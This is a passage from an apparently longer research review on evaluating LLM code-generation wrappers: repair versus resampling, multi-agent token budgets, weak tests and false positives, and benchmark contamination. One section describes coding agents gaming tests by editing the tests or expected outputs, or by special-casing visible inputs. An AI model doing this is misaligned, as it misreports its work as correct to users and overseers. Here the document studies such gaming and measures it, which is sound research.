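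With the smallest model, repair with test results scored 12.2 points higher than no retries but 6.1 points lower than blind retries. The test results added nothing measurable over the placebo at any model size. For the 7B model, the differences between the methods were not significant, but diagnosing the error first took 2.5 times as many output tokens as blind retries.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first attempt. After seeing its failed program, a model wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. Anchoring does less harm when the failed program is nearly right. Across six model set-ups, including two models from another developer, the loss from seeing the failed program tended to be smaller where the first-draft score was higher, ranging from 13.8 points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the strongest.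 Six set-ups are too few to establish a general pattern, but the explanation fits the finding by Olausson and colleagues that new drafts help more than repeated repairs.

Larger models may do better out of repair. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven newer models on HumanEval with up to four rounds of repair, and all of them improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points. For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five fresh samples per problem:

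| Model | One try | Up to five tries with repair | Five fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Resampling alone achieved most of the apparent gain from repair. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair scored 10.4 points above a single try but only 2.4 points, or four problems, above resampling. The smallest model did better without repair, as in Verma's experiment. The repair loop used the scoring tests and ran at temperature zero, while the fresh samples used 0.8, so the methods differed in more than feedback.

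The models eventually fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of programs that ran and gave the wrong answer, which require the model to find a fault in its own logic. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the rewrite helped every model for which Arimbur had a comparison. For Llama 3.3 70B, it raised the gain after two rounds from 6.7 to 12.2 points, although first-draft scores already differed by three points between those runs, before any repair prompt was used.

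A large repair gain can also reflect a poor baseline. When Arimbur turned on Qwen3's reasoning mode, the gain from repair rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but the final score fell from 92.7% to 89.0%. The first-draft score had dropped to 75.0% because the script that extracts the code failed on some of the long reasoning outputs. Many of the repairs probably just gave the model a second chance to produce output the script could read.

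### Several agents on one budget

Many wrappers split the work between model roles, often called agents, which might plan, write or test. Each agent needs instructions and has to read what the others have written. *PACE* (2026) expresses the cost as a formula. If K agents talk for T rounds with a total budget of B tokens, and S is the total number of tokens that go on instructions and message histories, then the budget left for each call is

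(B − S) / (K × T),

or zero if S exceeds B. With 12,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of overhead per agent, a single agent making one call has 11,000 tokens for its reasoning. Three agents talking for two rounds have 1,500 per call.

The formula doesn't show that one long line of reasoning is better than six short ones. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested this on questions that take several steps of inference and found that single agents consistently matched or beat multi-agent systems when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. These were not coding tasks, however. In coding, a separate agent can run tests and bring back new information.

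Recent studies of software tasks have more often measured each system's cost than given the systems equal budgets. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, compared systems that review code changes, all built on GPT-4o-mini. One used 18 agents, each looking for a different type of problem, and its single-agent counterpart had all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt. The single-agent systems did about as well or better and cost less. Since the multi-agent systems did no better even with a larger budget, matching the budgets would probably not have changed the result. However, language models scored most of the reviews, which is weaker evidence than running tests. *The Illusion of Agentic Complexity in README.md Generation* (2026) found that one agent writing project documentation matched the quality of several with 86% fewer tokens.

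Building a whole codebase should suit a team better, because different agents can work on different files. *CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with architects, developers and a tester. Across 104 tasks, its code passed 48.2% of the tests on average, compared with 43.3% for the earlier system CodeS. Its lead over the strongest rival was small enough that it could be due to chance. None of the systems completed a task in 520 attempts, so the gain was in partly working code.

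The best evidence for multiple agents comes from much larger budgets. *WybeCoder* (2026) generates programs together with proofs that they are correct, and its agents divide each proof into smaller goals. The paper measured when starting a second copy of a system becomes better than letting the first continue. That point came after about 22 model calls for agents working in sequence, and after about 1,200 for the multi-agent version, running on GPT-5. Researchers could easily miss this advantage if they compared the systems at 20 calls, and might think it universal if they compared them only at 1,000.

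### Samples, tokens, money and time

Budgets that are equal in one unit can be very unequal in another. Olausson and colleagues counted programs, so the explanations that came with the repairs did not count toward the budget. The overall pattern held when they counted all generated tokens instead. But when they also ran the steps one at a time and stopped at the first success, as someone using a chat assistant might, self-repair looked somewhat less useful.

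Applying the same stopping rule to both methods may reverse Arimbur's finding that repair always used fewer tokens than resampling. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arimbur reports 195,000 tokens for repair and 219,000 for resampling. But the repair loop stopped when a program passed, while the resampling total appears to include all five samples for every problem, or 820 programs at about 267 tokens each. The repair loop made 341 attempts, and the same number of fresh samples would have used about 91,000 tokens, less than half as many as repair. The same calculation favours resampling for the other three models, provided resampling would have needed about as many attempts as repair did.

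Token comparisons also depend on whether input is counted. *CangjieBench* (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a programming language with little public code to learn from. With Qwen3-Coder, a direct answer took about 1,000 tokens per task, and one of the agents took 221,000 to 248,000. Over 97% of the agent's tokens were input, mostly documentation and earlier turns. The agent used more than 220 times as many total tokens as the direct answer, but at most about 15 times as many output tokens. Chen and colleagues, who built PerfOrch, reported that two rival multi-agent systems used 1.5 to 7.5 times as many output code tokens as theirs. Including input could change that ratio considerably.

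*CangjieBench* found that the best method depended on the budget. With no limit on tokens, it was GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex coding agent. Under the budgets the paper considered practical, a single prompt with a summary of Cangjie's grammar was the better choice.

Ranking wrappers by monetary cost gives yet another order when a wrapper mixes models. In the experiments by Olausson and colleagues, a repair tree had the same number of programs whether Code Llama or GPT-4 wrote the explanations, but each GPT-4 explanation required a paid call, while Code Llama can run on a home computer. Providers also tend to charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, so an agent that mostly reads costs less than one that mostly writes, even if both use the same number of tokens.

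Methods that can run in parallel have an advantage in speed. Zhong and colleagues measured about 17 seconds for one round of LDB. Each round depends on the last, so ten take nearly three minutes. Ten fresh samples can run at once, and if a sample takes as long as one of LDB's rewrites, all ten could be ready in about eight seconds. Someone waiting for an answer might therefore prefer resampling even if LDB used fewer tokens.

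Systems ranked differently by token use than by running time in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026). Single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average, but multi-agent runs took the longest. The two groups had different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better. *AgentBalance* (2025) measures accuracy separately under token-cost limits and time limits, and includes HumanEval among its benchmarks.

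Programming contests instead limit the number of submissions. In *ARIADNE*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their tree-search system and its rivals the same number of submissions on a set of 13 contest problems. With one submission per problem, *ARIADNE* solved three problems and the best rival solved one. With three submissions, the counts were six and four, and with five, they were seven and five. Before submitting, the system can write its own tests and repair its program many times, and none of that counts against the limit. The comparison is fair for a contestant, but a customer paying by the token would need one with equal token budgets.

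## What happens when a wrapper retries against weak tests

At equal budgets, sampling new programs works about as well as most ways of repairing earlier ones. But each extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass the tests. Even HumanEval's hidden tests miss many errors, as researchers found when they wrote far more tests.

### How EvalPlus extended HumanEval

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, counted an average of 9.6 tests per HumanEval problem, or 7.3 without the four problems that had more than 100 random checks each. One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program passed every original test even though it sorted the shared elements and then turned them into a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order.

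Their project, EvalPlus, produces more tests for each problem in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing tests and writes about 30 new inputs, aiming for difficult cases.
2. A script makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more.
3. Hand-written rules, which 83 of the problems have, discard inputs that the problem doesn't allow.
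4. The reference solution supplies the expected output for each input, and any program that gives a different output fails.

The result, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, most of them redundant. GPT-4 scored almost the same on a reduced version with 16 tests per problem. Liu and colleagues selected those tests partly for their ability to catch other models' wrong programs.

The fourth step needs correct reference solutions, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all of them. They found defects in 18 of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution, which checks whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999. It was supposed to reject days below 1 or above 30 in the four 30-day months, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject days above 30 in every month. None of the original tests exposed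 the mistake.

Scores fell for almost every model. These are some of the 2023 results, with one program per problem:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 |

GPT-4 lost 12.2 points on HumanEval+, more than the 10.9 that Reflexion's loop had added to its HumanEval score. Some rankings also changed. ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beat Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests, but both open models beat it on HumanEval+. Phind-CodeLlama led by six problems and WizardCoder-CodeLlama by two, so WizardCoder-CodeLlama's lead could easily be chance. Two pairs of much weaker models also swapped places, each by a single problem.

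Models have improved a lot since then, and Kadam reports that the strongest ones now score near the maximum on HumanEval+ too. A wrapper can therefore add little to a frontier model's score on HumanEval+, and the main experiments on weak tests used older models.

### The limit on resampling

Suppose each program a model draws is correct with probability p, and wrong but able to pass the tests with probability f. Otherwise it fails the tests and the wrapper draws again, up to K times. The wrapper submits a correct program on draw k if the first k − 1 programs fail and the next one is correct, which has probability (1 − p − f)ᵏ⁻¹ × p. Adding these up over K draws gives

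accuracy = [p / (p + f)] × [1 − (1 − p − f)ᴷ].

The first bracket is the chance that a passing program is correct, which extra draws don't change. The second is the chance that at least one of the K draws passes, which approaches 1 as K grows. Accuracy therefore can't exceed p / (p + f), no matter how many draws the wrapper makes.

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the outcomes are as follows.

| Tries | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Nothing passes |
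|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| 5 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 75% | 25% | 0% |

A stronger model that scores 80% in one try stays ahead of this weaker model no matter how many times the weaker one retries against these weak tests. With a perfect checker, the weaker model would overtake it on the fifth try, at 83%.

The formula assumes that the tests never reject a correct program. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general version without that assumption. If the tests accept only a fraction t of correct programs, the ceiling becomes tp / (tp + f). In the example, tests that reject half of the correct programs would lower it from 75% to 60%. If f is zero, these rejections don't lower the ceiling, because the wrapper can retry until a correct program passes. Otherwise, each rejection gives a wrong program another chance to pass first.

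Iyengar also shows that false positives reduce accuracy only slightly when they are rare and the wrapper makes few tries. Accuracy after K tries is at most K × f lower than it would be if no wrong program could pass the tests. With f at 0.002, the loss is at most one percentage point after five tries, but it could be far larger after five hundred.

### Weaker models against one GPT-4o attempt

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, since revised), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling on real problems. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model. They used HumanEval's original tests as a wrapper's checker, and HumanEval+ to determine which of the passing programs were correct. For each problem, the share of passing programs that were correct estimates p / (p + f). Averaging this share over the problems gives the accuracy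 that a model could reach with unlimited draws.

The weaker a model was in a single attempt, the more often its passing programs were wrong. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-attempt score, so no amount of resampling against those tests would have let them match it. The same pattern appeared on MBPP+, with 50 programs per problem.

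A subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. The estimates are less certain for the weakest models, because on some problems none of their programs passed. Stroebl and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem from one such model, Command Light, and on many problems none of them passed.

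Iyengar re-analysed the same data and reported an apparently opposite result, that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass the original tests. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can be true because this one is a share of wrong programs, while the earlier one is a share of passing programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. False positives are then 1.35% of all its programs and 12% of those that pass. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, with 31% of its wrong programs passing, false positives are 3.1% of all programs but only 3% of those that pass, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. The ceiling on resampling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong.

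Some of the false positives are more serious than others. A program from CodeGen-6B had a clear bug. It was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program raised an error when given an empty list, while HumanEval+ requires it to return an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that many problem descriptions don't specify what to do in such cases.

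In a separate experiment, the prompt asked for a particular naming style, short lines or a comment on every line. Across all the models and all four measures, false positives (programs that passed only the original tests) followed these instructions less often than correct programs did. A user who keeps retrying may therefore end up with code that is harder to read as well as wrong. Problem difficulty could account for some of this difference, if harder problems make both bugs and careless formatting more likely.

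### When wrong answers have a cost

Accuracy treats a wrong program and no program as equally bad. In practice, a wrong program that has passed its tests may end up in a product, while a wrapper that finds nothing just leaves the user to write the function. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, the expected reward after K tries is

[(p − cf) / (p + f)] × [1 − (1 − p − f)ᴷ].

Under this formula, each extra try on a single problem helps if p is greater than cf, and not trying at all is best if p is smaller, so there is never a reason to stop after a few tries. But a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, and the wrapper isn't told which is which. After several failures the problem is probably hard, so a program that then passes is less likely to be correct.

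Stroebl and colleagues give rough figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the problems are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per draw, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. If a wrong program costs as much as a correct one is worth, those figures give these average rewards per problem:

| Tries allowed | From easy problems | From hard problems | Total |
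|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | −0.037 | 0.449 |
| 2 | 0.533 | −0.061 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.538 | −0.076 | 0.461 |
| Unlimited | 0.538 | −0.106 | 0.432 |

Two tries are best, and unlimited retrying is worse than a single attempt. The model has solved nearly all the easy problems by the second try, so on later tries it mostly submits wrong answers to hard ones.

The real samples showed the same pattern. Stroebl and colleagues shuffled each model's 200 programs 1,000 times and computed the average reward for every number of tries, using several penalties for a wrong program. The best number of tries was often below 10. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At high enough penalties, it was zero.

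The result varies by model family, however. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives became more common only gradually with more tries, so many more tries were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also don't estimate how much harm a wrong program does in any real setting, which would be much lower for a programmer who reviews every line than for a company that deploys the code automatically.

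### Why the problem disappears from a HumanEval score

If the tests that guide the wrapper also produce the score, every program that passes counts as correct. The model with p = 0.3 and f = 0.1 then scores 92% after five tries, although it solves only 69% of the problems, and its score approaches 100% with more tries. Suppose the stronger model writes a correct program on 80% of tries and a wrong program that passes on another 4%, so it scores 84% with a single try. The wrapped model appears to lead by 8 points when it actually trails by 11.

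ExecuGraph, PerfOrch and Arimbur's repair loops all ran the same tests used for scoring, so their results can't show how many of the programs they accepted were wrong. Reflexion's low false-positive rate on HumanEval is also uncertain, because it was measured with the original hidden tests, which would have missed any error that only HumanEval+ catches.

The Princeton re-runs are less affected by this problem, since retry and warming ran only the visible tests. But the hidden tests are also weak, so some of warming's 3.6-point gain over GPT-4 alone may come from wrong programs that passed both sets. Stroebl and colleagues, who had all worked on those re-runs, write that their later findings weaken the case for resampling to raise accuracy. The comparison between warming and LDB is less affected, because weak visible tests can let wrong programs through with either method.

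HumanEval+ can also show when choosing among samples lowers correctness. With both Gemma models Kadam tested, submitting the best-ranked of several samples lowered correctness on the hidden tests. Plain resampling can't lower correctness under the formula, because it only tries again when nothing has passed. Kadam's ranking also used warnings from a code-analysis tool, so it could place a tidy wrong program above an untidy correct one. On contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by a clear margin.

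### Tests that models write themselves

Stroebl and colleagues used the full original set of human-written tests, which is more than a wrapper on HumanEval would normally see. A real user often has no tests and has to rely on ones the model writes. In the earlier self-repair experiments, wrong expected outputs caused most of the harm, but for resampling, gaps in the tests matter at least as much.

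In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), human reviewers judged 21% of model-written unit tests to be both correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete, so they would accept some wrong programs. Verdicts from these tests barely agreed with those from expert-written tests, with a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Newer models write better tests, but their quality varies. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) measured, on engineering simulation problems, how often a model's tests accepted the reference solution and rejected every faulty program. GPT-6 Astra's tests did both 82.6% of the time, Claude Opus 5's 64.6% and Gemini 4 Argon's 53.2%. Gemini 4 Argon was slightly better than Claude Opus 5 at writing the programs (82.4% against 78.8%), so skill at coding doesn't reliably predict skill at testing.

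When a model writes its own tests, they may also miss errors in its program because both rest on the same misunderstanding. *Verification Trap* (2026) added a false statement to HumanEval+ and MBPP problems, telling the model that the input list was already sorted. The model then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the tests most likely to catch a program that relies on the false statement. An irrelevant statement did not have this effect. In the formula, this kind of misunderstanding both lowers p and raises f, and drawing more programs from the same prompt doesn't remove it.

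### Programs written to fit the tests

Blind resampling finds false positives by luck, but a coding agent can also write code aimed at passing particular tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes several ways agents do this on software tasks. Some change the tests or their expected outputs, and others write code that works only for the sample inputs or file names they can see. For the odd-numbers problem, the crudest version would be a program that recognises the three example lists and returns 12, 9 and 0.

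A repair loop that shows the model each failed test with its expected answer gives it enough information to special-case that test. If the model does so, f rises from one round to the next and the ceiling falls, which makes the ceiling harder to calculate than when f is fixed. Blind retries don't have this problem, although a model can still special-case the examples in its original prompt.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures such behaviour on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents develop each program against visible tests that check its features one at a time. Their pass rates on those tests looked uniform, but they exploited the tests to varying degrees. A user who saw only the visible results could not have told the sound programs from the others, and the programs are too long for most people to review by hand.

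### Harder tasks and better checkers

The size of the problem depends on the tests, and HumanEval's may be unusually weak. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, and found that wrong programs rarely passed the public tests. On most problems none passed, though on a few, many did. Resampling still gained little there, because no model ever solved most of the problems.

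Checkers for large software tasks may wrongly reject work more often than they wrongly accept it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in the checkers for a set of such tasks. Of these, 24 made the checkers reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. The audit may exaggerate the imbalance, since people are more likely to investigate an unexpected failure than an undeserved pass.

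A checker that is too strict can lower the score when an agent has only one attempt per issue. Iyengar examined an agent that resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified under that limit. Submitting only the patches that a language model judged more likely right than wrong reduced this to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches and the agent couldn't try again. A stricter threshold became worthwhile when the agent had more attempts.

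Better tests also raise the ceiling on resampling. In the example with p = 0.3, the weaker model can match an 80% model only if f is below 0.075. Reducing f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises its ceiling from 75% to 97%, and five tries then reach 82%. A proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so f is zero for whatever the proof covers. But few programming tasks come with a formal statement of what the program should do, so most wrappers still rely on tests.

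## Contamination studies and rewritten problems

If a model saw a HumanEval problem and its solution during training, it may produce a correct program by reproducing that solution, and testing the program will not reveal this. OpenAI published the problems in July 2021, and anyone has been able to copy them since.

Most research on contamination estimates how much it inflates a score. The case for a wrapper depends on the difference between two scores from the same model. Contamination may raise both scores, so its effect on the difference is less obvious.

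### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the benchmark in the training data. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, as its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes. The researchers stripped spaces and symbols from the problems and the training data, then picked three random 50-character strings from each problem. They flagged a problem if any of its strings appeared in the training data, which was the case for 25% of HumanEval. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on all the problems and 65.58% on the unflagged ones. (The 67.0%, and the 48.1% for GPT-3.5 in the same table, match the two baselines in Andrew Ng's letter.)

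These figures imply a score of about 71% on the flagged problems, or 29 out of 41. A gap of six points on so few problems could easily be due to chance, so the check gives little sign that contamination inflated the score. But the check covered only the text of the questions, and a small change in wording can hide a match. OpenAI also didn't explicitly check the data it used to train the model after pretraining.

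Comparing scores on flagged and unflagged problems measures the effect of contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. In the same report, GPT-4 scored 64.1% on the flagged multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, and 83.6% on the rest. Seeing a question in training is unlikely to make it harder, so the flagged questions were probably harder to begin with.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, instead searched for the solutions in two public training sets, the Pile and the Stack. They compared each reference solution with every stretch of code of the same length. For each problem, they then ran the 500 closest matches through a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. They counted a solution as seen if either comparison gave a perfect match.

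| Model | Training set | HumanEval solutions seen | Score on all problems | Score without the seen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | The Stack | 18.9% | 30.5% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | The Pile | 12.2% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-12B | The Pile | 12.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The developers of the Stack had already tried to remove HumanEval and MBPP by matching text, and the search still found traces of both.

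Difficulty is a problem here too, because short, common functions are both easier to write and more likely to appear in other people's code. Riddell and colleagues therefore checked how one model scored on the problems another had seen. This works well on MBPP. StarCoderBase scored 71.2% on the 104 problems it had seen and 33.8% on the others. CodeGen-NL, which had seen almost none of those 104, scored 11.5% on them, below its overall 19.6%, so they were not especially easy. The comparison doesn't work on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack. The drops in the table could come from memory, the loss of easy problems, or both.

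The search probably missed some contamination, because it covered only parts of the training data and one solution per problem. It also produced false matches, such as a perfect similarity score from the plagiarism detector for two functions that count different things, one the positive numbers in a list and the other the values of zero or less. Training on similar solutions doesn't guarantee success, either. StarCoderBase failed some MBPP problems even though similar solutions appeared ten or more times in its training data.

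### Training on reworded problems

A search can find contamination but can't measure how much a model gains from it. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured this gain in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* by contaminating models on purpose. They rewrote the HumanEval problems with different names, coding styles and implementations, fine-tuned two CodeLlama models on the rewritten versions, and tested them on the original problems.

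| Extra training | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| HumanEval translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| HumanEval reworded in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| The original problems | 100% | 100% |

After training on the reworded problems, the 13B model scored 14 points higher than GPT-4 had in OpenAI's report. A standard check for matching ten-word sequences detected none of the reworded problems. Yang and colleagues' two-step method did much better. It finds the most similar training examples, then asks GPT-4 whether each is a reworded test problem.

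They then ran this method on real training sets. In a sample of the Stack, they found versions of 31 HumanEval problems, the same number that Riddell and colleagues found with a different method, though not necessarily the same problems. They also found versions of 21 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises generated by an OpenAI model. A developer can therefore contaminate a model by training it on generated exercises, without copying the benchmark.

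Contamination can be hard to distinguish from ordinary practice, though. One of the CodeAlpaca matches is an exercise in summing all numbers from 1 to n, which any collection of beginners' exercises might include. The fine-tuning experiment is also close to a worst case, since a model trained on a few reworded problems among millions of other files will probably memorize less. The experiment shows roughly how large the effect can get, but not how much contamination contributed to any released model's score.

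### Changed, dated and newly written problems

Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't check it for benchmark problems and test the models on changed problems instead. EvoEval uses a language model to turn HumanEval problems into new ones. If a model scores lower on the new problems, it may have memorised the originals, or the new problems may be harder. HumanEval+ can't be used this way because it keeps the original problems.

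A changed benchmark can also miss memorisation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. When they reworded the questions or changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models. In the CodeLlama experiment, by contrast, the models applied what they had learned from reworded problems to the originals. Those models were far larger and were trained on the contaminated data last, and either difference might explain the result. So rewording a benchmark may expose a small model that has memorised the exact text but not a larger one that has learned the solutions more flexibly.

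Evaluators can also use problems that appeared after the model's training ended. LiveCodeBench records the release date of each contest problem, so evaluators can leave out the older ones. However, developers don't always disclose when training ended, and the date they publish may cover only pretraining. A new contest problem may also resemble an old one. The Princeton group's second round, with models from June 2023, was a weaker version of this check.

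Researchers can also write new problems and keep them private until the test. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) introduced such a set, LBPP, which is about the size of HumanEval. Its developers used a model to filter the problems and deliberately made them harder, so a lower score on LBPP than on HumanEval does not by itself indicate contamination. Publishing a new set also exposes it to the same contamination risk as HumanEval, which was itself newly written when it was released.

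*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* describes three routes to contamination. The training data can include the benchmark itself, or generated exercises that resemble it. Developers can also choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, which can favour a version that suits HumanEval even if its training data contain none of the problems.

### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

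Recent work on contamination has focused on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. The fixes for these bugs are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem to test what they had memorized. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem's text for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked that its prompts did not reveal too much.

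In one problem from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its reasoning mentioned that Django 4.1 might have added this parameter. A model with no memory of Django's later code could write a correct fix and still fail the tests. Such flaws may be common among the hardest problems. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

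This shows that models remember some of the fixes, but not how much their scores depend on remembering them. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured that more directly by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points.

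Disguising the code could lower scores simply by making it harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied the same disguise to bugs from after the models' release. The agents took more steps on these bugs, but their scores held up, so memorization is the more likely reason for the drop on SWE-bench Verified.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) instead compared problems within the benchmark. They first tested whether a model could complete distinctive lines from a project, which would suggest that the project was in its training data. They then checked whether the fix for each bug was still in the project's code when the model's training ended. For models in the Claude 4 family, this method flagged 326 of the 500 problems. Without the flagged problems, the scores of the ten leading submissions were 5.2% to 11.8% lower in relative terms.

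Some of that drop occurs because the remaining problems are harder, not because of memory. Problems that would take a person one to four hours make up 14% of the remaining problems, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. OpenHands, an open-source wrapper, scored 70.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 on the full benchmark and 62.1% on the unflagged problems. If its success rate at each level of difficulty had stayed the same, the harder mix of problems would have lowered its score to 67.3%, which accounts for more than a third of the drop.

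Wu and colleagues also report that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for models from 2025, and conclude that newer models generalise better. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view, that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. The two claims may apply to different problems in the benchmark. A strong model can solve most of the benchmark without remembering anything, so removing the flagged problems changes its score only a little. Among the few problems it still fails, many have flawed tests that may be hard to pass without remembering the original fix. If so, contamination matters most when comparing the best systems, and wrapper developers tend to report small differences between those systems.

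Other recent checks look for copying in a model's answers. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and test-writing tasks, compared successful solutions with the original ones. On refactoring, Claude Opus 4.7's solutions had similarity scores of only 0.10 and 0.16 on two measures. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but the model could still have remembered which file to change. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) gives a model the same problem in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will be the same each time. However, an easy problem with one obvious solution would also get matching answers.

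### How contamination could change a gain

Contamination can affect a wrapper's gain in several ways, which push in different directions.

Contamination can raise the baseline and leave less room for improvement. If a wrapper repaired 30% of a model's failures, it would add 19.2 points to CodeLlama 13B's original score of 36.0%, but only 5.7 points to its score of 81.1% after training on the reworded problems. Yang and colleagues measured both scores, but they did not test whether a wrapper repairs the same share of failures before and after that training. If it does, contamination makes the wrapper look less useful than it is.

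Repeated tries could have the opposite effect if the model has only partly memorised a solution. A fully memorised solution should appear on the first try, so retrying would add nothing. But if the model produces the memorised solution in one draw out of five, the chance of getting it at least once in five draws is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Retrying would then raise the score by finding an answer that was in the training data.

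This is a conjecture, although the experiments on the mathematics test make it a little more plausible. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination. But scores barely changed up to a temperature of 0.56, and at higher temperatures the models reproduced short memorised solutions better than long ones. HumanEval solutions are short, and the Princeton group's warming wrapper never went above 0.5, so its retries could still have produced memorised solutions. However, the models Schaeffer and colleagues tested had at most 344 million parameters, and their experiment did not measure what a second or third try would add.

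A familiar problem might also make model-written tests more accurate, because a model that remembers the solution can work out the right outputs. This is also a conjecture, but it would help explain why far fewer wrong programs passed Reflexion's own tests on HumanEval than on MBPP. However, MBPP was fairly familiar too. *MHPP* (2024) used a leakage detector that flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test problems as contaminated. HumanEval's descriptions also usually include worked examples, which a model can copy into its tests. A more direct experiment would have a model write tests for old and new problems in the same format and check the expected outputs against reference solutions.

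### Comparing gains on old and fresh problems

The way to find out which effect is larger is to run the baseline and the wrapper on two sets of problems, one that the model may have seen and one that it can't have seen. With W for the wrapper's score and B for the baseline's, the result is

(W_old − B_old) − (W_fresh − B_fresh).

A positive number means that the wrapper gained more on the familiar problems. A negative one means that familiarity left it less to add.

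The two sets have to be equally hard, since a gain also depends on how many problems the baseline leaves unsolved. Researchers can check this by testing a model whose training ended before either set existed, which should score about the same on both. For HumanEval, few models are old enough, because training must have ended before mid-2021. Alternatively, researchers can disguise the old and new problems in the same way, as Chen and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified.

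It would also take many problems. Suppose a wrapper fixes a share g of them and breaks a share l. The gain is g − l, and its variance on n problems is

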